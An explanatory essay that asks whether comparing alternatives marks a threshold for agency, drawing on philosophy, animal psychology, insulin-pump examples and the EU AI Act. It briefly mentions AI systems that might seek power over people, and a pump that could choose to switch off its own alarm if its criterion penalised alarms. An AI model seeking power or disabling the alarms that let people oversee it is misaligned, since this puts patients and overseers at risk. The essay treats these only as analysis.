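In 2020 Richard Ngo listed six traits of goal-directed systems. Such a system understands that it is part of the world and affects it (self-awareness). It considers a wide range of plans, including long ones (planning), and chooses among them by the value of their outcomes (consequentialism). It considers effects far away or far in the future (scale), works as a whole to carry out the plan it judges best (coherence), and adapts its plans when circumstances change (flexibility).

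Ngo says that none of the six traits is binary, so considering "a wide range of plans" is a matter of degree, even though it sounds like a numerical threshold. A GPS navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it sends drivers around congestion, and it may have slight amounts of some other traits. A calculator probably has none. Ngo's list also separates how many plans a system considers from how it scores them, while the threshold claim combines the two. A program that ranked ten thousand routes by stored star ratings would rate high on planning but low on consequentialism.

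Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe three "pillars of agency", each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions, or options, open to a system. Goal-directedness is preferring one outcome to another, other things being equal. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no goal in their sense, but one that deliberately gives one class twice the weight of another does. By this standard, the spam filter that treats junking a real message as worse than delivering spam has a preference, whichever method it uses. Bengio and colleagues also say that a chess network that proposes a move instantly plans implicitly, while a program that searches through lines of play plans explicitly. Explicit comparison is one way to use intelligence, but they do not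 require it for agency.

Chai and Railton (2025) list seven capacities in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper they updated in July 2026, and comparing alternatives involves four of them. These are representing the system's surroundings and available behaviours, having goals or values, assigning expected values to the behaviours, and selecting one by expected value or some other criterion. The other three are planning, learning from the difference between what the system expected and what happened, and doing all this without outside control. The route planner is strong in the first four but learns nothing from its trips. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva is an agent, provided one keeps its limits in mind.

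Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five dimensions of agency: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without help), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). A system at the lower end of goal-directedness seeks certain conditions in many situations and restores them after a disturbance. Comparing alternatives comes in toward the upper end, where a system works out the expected value of each possible action from its possible outcomes and takes the best. Dung contrasts this with habitual control, in which a system has learned the values of the actions themselves and doesn't represent their outcomes.

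The planner with the star ratings resembles a habitual system, but it still scores several roads and acts on the comparison. Dung's contrast therefore concerns whether the scores come from predicted outcomes or stored values, not whether a system compares options.

The table applies Dung's dimensions to three of the kinds of example he gives. A person with locked-in syndrome is fully conscious but can move little more than their eyes.

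| Dimension | Bacterium | Game-playing program trained by trial and error | Person with locked-in syndrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal | Higher if it predicts outcomes | High |
| Autonomy | Minimal | At least minimal | High |
| Efficacy | Minimal | Low, because its world is virtual | Lacking |
| Planning | None | At least minimal | High |
| Intentionality | None | Doubtful | High |

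Dung says that one system literally has more agency than another only if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one. Oddly, this would make it false that the person who dictates with the eyes has more agency than a bacterium, because the bacterium has some efficacy and the person has none. Dung could answer that such comparisons usually refer to one dimension, or that dictating with the eyes is a way of affecting the world. Either way, agency on this account is not a single scale on which one could mark a cutoff. MacDermott and colleagues reach a similar result in their post on causality, which uses eight dimensions. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, exceeds people in coherence but has far fewer options.

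*Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) gives this variety as a reason to prefer the adjective "agentic" to the noun "agent". *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) likewise lists characteristics of *increasing* agency rather than defining agency as binary.

### Degrees above a minimum

Agency can come in degrees and still have a threshold, just as debts vary in size but some people have none. Dung holds that a system without minimal goal-directedness is not an agent at all, because the other four dimensions are about how it pursues its goals. A pocket calculator does not meet this minimum because it does not seek out or maintain any condition. Bacteria do meet it, so the minimum requires much less than comparing options.

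Bengio and colleagues call a system agentic only if it has all three pillars, so removing any one would remove its agency. They propose building a "Scientist AI" that explains data and answers questions without goals of its own. It could assign probabilities to many competing theories, but it would be weighing descriptions of the world rather than courses of action.

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) sets a minimum of five elements for agency: perception, standing commitments, a judgement of what matters in the present situation, limits on what the system may do, and feedback. A system that lacks any of them is not an agent, however capable it is. Above the minimum, the degree of agency depends on how fully the elements are present, and especially on whether the system decides for itself when to act. Ferreira's example is a personal assistant that receives a work alert,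 messages about a school event and a health warning within a few minutes, and has to decide whether to interrupt its user, wait, ask or do nothing. This decision resembles weighing alternatives, but a system that acts only when told can still meet the minimum.

### Testing options in the world or in the head

In his 1995 book *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett distinguished four kinds of creature by how they find out what works. Suppose an island has five kinds of berry. One is nourishing, one is deadly and three merely taste bad. A *Darwinian* creature inherits a fixed preference for one kind of berry, so over generations those born preferring the nourishing berry leave the most offspring. A *Skinnerian* creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, tries berries and repeats what turns out well. If it tries them in random order, it has a 50% chance of eating the deadly one before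 it finds the nourishing one.

A *Popperian* creature, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, tests its options in a model before it acts. If it can predict from a berry's smell that eating the berry would be deadly, it can reject the berry without tasting it. A *Gregorian* creature, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also uses tools that others have made, including words, so it can learn about the berry from a warning.

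Only Popperian and Gregorian creatures weigh alternatives by comparing their predicted results, but alternatives are tested in every case. Natural selection tests them across a population of Darwinian creatures, and a Skinnerian creature tests them through successive attempts. Testing them in the head is faster and safer, which is a good reason to draw a line there. But Dennett was describing ways of improving behaviour, and agency need not begin at that line.

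The order of the steps may also not hold for machines. Dennett's Gregorian creatures can do everything Popperian ones can, and more. MacDermott and colleagues think that language models probably belong on the Gregorian level, because they learn from human text and from instructions in a prompt. But a model could have the Gregorian ability without the Popperian one. For example, it could follow a written warning about a berry without predicting what would happen if it ate one.

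The psychologist Michael Tomasello gives the number of plans a larger role in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022). He uses lizards as models for the earliest vertebrate agents, which pursue goals but make only go-or-no-go decisions. A lizard that notices an insect either strikes or holds back. Mammals such as squirrels can imagine more than one plan and choose between them. A squirrel might jump to the next branch or climb down and go around. Great apes can also reflect on their own decisions and understand causes, and humans can form joint goals and hold one another to shared norms.

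In Tomasello's account, the lizard is already an agent, and choosing between plans makes the squirrel an agent of a different type. One could object that the lizard also compares two options, striking and holding back, but whether it does depends on how it decides. It compares them if it estimates what it would gain from each, but if it strikes whenever the insect is close enough, it is only checking one plan against a standard.

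### A gradual change that looks like a break

Psychologists can test whether an animal acts on predicted outcomes, and Dung suggests that similar tests could work for machines. In an experiment that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981, rats learned to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the researchers then made some of the rats ill after they ate that food. When these rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered food, they pressed it less than the others did. They had never become ill after pressing, so they must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had learned about the food. But Adams later found that rats with much more training kept pressing. The same kind of animal can therefore act on predicted outcomes or fail to, depending on how much training it has had.

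An animal may also be partly on both sides. Suppose a rat's score for pressing the lever is a mixture of a stored habit value *H* and a value *P* that it predicts from the outcome:

score = (1 − *w*) × *H* + *w* × *P*

The weight *w* is 0 for pure habit and 1 for pure prediction. Suppose *H* is 10 after long training, *P* falls to −10 after the illness, and not pressing scores 0. Pressing then scores 10 − 20*w*, so the rat presses if *w* is below 0.5 and stops if it is above. An observer would see two kinds of rat, although *w* can change smoothly between them. The switching point also depends on how bad the outcome is. If the food is only mildly unpleasant and *P* is −5, the rat keeps pressing until *w* reaches two thirds.

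This model still has a sharp break at *w* = 0, where no predicted outcome could make the rat stop. At any higher weight, a bad enough outcome would. Someone who thinks comparing predicted outcomes is a threshold for agency can put the threshold there. But if *w* is 0.01, *P* has to fall below −990 before the rat stops, so few experiments would distinguish that rat from one that acts purely from habit.

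Chai and Railton suggest that types of agent may correspond to clusters of systems with similar abilities. This would make the question partly empirical. If most animals were either lizard-like or squirrel-like, with few in between, Tomasello's division would reflect a real grouping among them. It would still be less useful for machines, because an engineer can set *w* to any value.

### The argument from one more option

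A critic can reject any numerical threshold for agency by arguing that evaluating one more option never turns a system into an agent. If 99 options are not enough, neither are 100, and the same holds for any other number.

This argument has the form of an ancient puzzle about heaps. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, yet a million grains can make one. Plausible small steps can therefore lead to a false conclusion. The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't show that the two ends don't differ.

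However, we already know that the conclusion is false for heaps. We don't know that evaluating a million options makes a system an agent, and query planners are a reason to doubt it. The same reasoning may therefore reach a true conclusion when it is used to argue that no number of options is *sufficient* for agency.

The argument can also run downwards, against the claim that comparison is *necessary*. A person who considers 1,000 plans is an agent. Taking away one plan never stops her from being an agent, so she is still one when she considers a single plan. A defender of comparison can accept every step except the last. A change in one plan's score can change what she does only if she has at least two plans. Going from two plans to one removes that possibility, while going from 100 to 99 does not. The argument is therefore a problem for high thresholds but not for a threshold of two. When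 options are random, adding a second option also brings a larger average gain than adding any later one.

But the break between one option and two may depend on whether a system can compare options, rather than on how many it has. A route planner with one road on its map runs the same loop it would run with more roads, but only once. If someone adds a second road, the planner compares the two without any change to its code. A thermostat connected to a second heater would not start comparing the two, because it has no procedure for doing so. If the important change is from reacting to comparing, a planner with only one road has already made it. This fits the view that an agent must be *able* to compare, on which the number of options doesn't matter in itself.

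Even a real break need not be the beginning of agency. A child's first word is one, but few people would say that the child becomes an agent by speaking it. Tomasello holds that the first agents came before the ability to choose between plans. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, put genuine agency much later. They argue that current AI systems lack it, partly because such systems work within objectives that people programmed in advance.

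### What would a threshold be for?

Where to draw the line for agency depends partly on what the line is for. Suppose two insulin pumps treat patients with diabetes. The first uses a small neural network, trained on past patients' records, to turn a blood glucose reading directly into a dose. The second uses equations, written by engineers, for how insulin affects glucose. It simulates each whole-number dose from 0 to 10 units and gives the one it predicts will bring glucose closest to 6 millimoles per litre. If the reading is 12 and each unit lowers it by 2, the second pump gives 3 units, and we can suppose the first does too.

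For *predicting behaviour*, it matters that only the second pump compares doses. Doctors may decide that glucose must never fall below 4, and that a unit might lower it by as much as 3. Three units could then lower the patient's glucose from 12 to 3, but two could lower it only to 6. Once an engineer adds the new rule, the simulating pump gives 2 units. The network keeps giving 3 units until someone retrains it or adds a separate check.

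Comparison matters less here for *judging risk*. If the sensor sticks at 20, the original simulating pump gives 7 units, and the network would probably give a large dose too. The maximum dose and the alarm protect the patient in both cases. Adding a hundred intermediate doses would hardly change the danger, but adding the single option "switch off the alarm" could make the pump much less safe without making it an agent, especially if the criterion deducted points for each alarm.

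Ngo stresses the *kinds* of plan a system considers because he was asking which AI systems might seek power over people. A system that considers only plans for splitting up a question is unlikely to come up with a plan to acquire resources. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) leaves out comparing alternatives altogether. It proposes three dimensions of agency: how rigid a system's preferences are, how far it works without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal when its first attempts fail.

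Neither pump seems to be a candidate for bearing responsibility. If a patient is harmed, people will look to the manufacturer, the hospital or the doctor, however many doses the pump simulated. Facal (2026) notes in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that AI researchers often describe agents without supposing that they bear moral responsibility in any strong sense. van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, would restrict the word "agent" to systems that things can be "up to". Ferreira separates responsibility from the degree of agency, holding that as long as someone has authorised a system to act on their behalf, they are responsible for what it does, and that its owner is responsible if nobody has authorised it.

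For *applying a law*, a line can be useful even if nothing changes abruptly there. Many countries let people vote from their eighteenth birthday, although nobody becomes mature overnight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, even though one more calculation makes no difference to the risk. The argument from one more option therefore doesn't count against a legal line. But a legal limit on the number of options would be easy to avoid in practice. A manufacturer facing a limit of ten could reduce the pump's eleven options to six by offering doses in steps of two units.

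### Chess programs under the AI Act

The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The definition does not require the system to compare options. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain how to apply the definition, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

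In a section on systems outside the definition, the guidelines give the example of a chess program that uses minimax search with a heuristic evaluation of positions. Minimax assumes that the opponent will make the best reply. If one move leads to a position worth 3 or −5, depending on the reply, and another leads to 1 or 0, the program compares the worst cases, −5 and 0, and plays the second move. It weighs alternatives in the full sense, often over a great many positions. The guidelines contrast such programs with systems that learn from data, and National Law Review's *Understanding the Scope of "Artificial Intelligence (AI) System" Definition* (2025) reads them as excluding chess programs based solely on minimax. However, the guidelines say only that such systems "may" fall outside the definition, and that no list can settle the matter automatically.

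The guidelines are less clear about mathematical optimisation. They exclude systems that speed up or approximate well-established optimisation methods, for example by allocating a satellite's bandwidth, on the ground that these do not go beyond "basic data processing". Yet they also list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' response to the version released that February, objected that the treatment of optimisation contradicts the Act's explanatory text. The law firm Linklaters called the exclusion odd, because many AI tools only solve optimisation problems.

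The line therefore depends much more on how people built a system than on whether it compares options. The chess network that picks a move in a single pass learned from data, so it probably counts as an AI system, while a minimax program that examines millions of positions probably does not. The trained insulin pump would probably count too, unless a basic statistical rule could do its job equally well. The simulating pump might not, since engineers wrote its equations and its search by hand. So the simulating pump, which compares doses, is more likely than the trained one to fall outside the Act. This doesn't determine which pump is an agent, because the definition covers only AI systems and doesn't mention agents.
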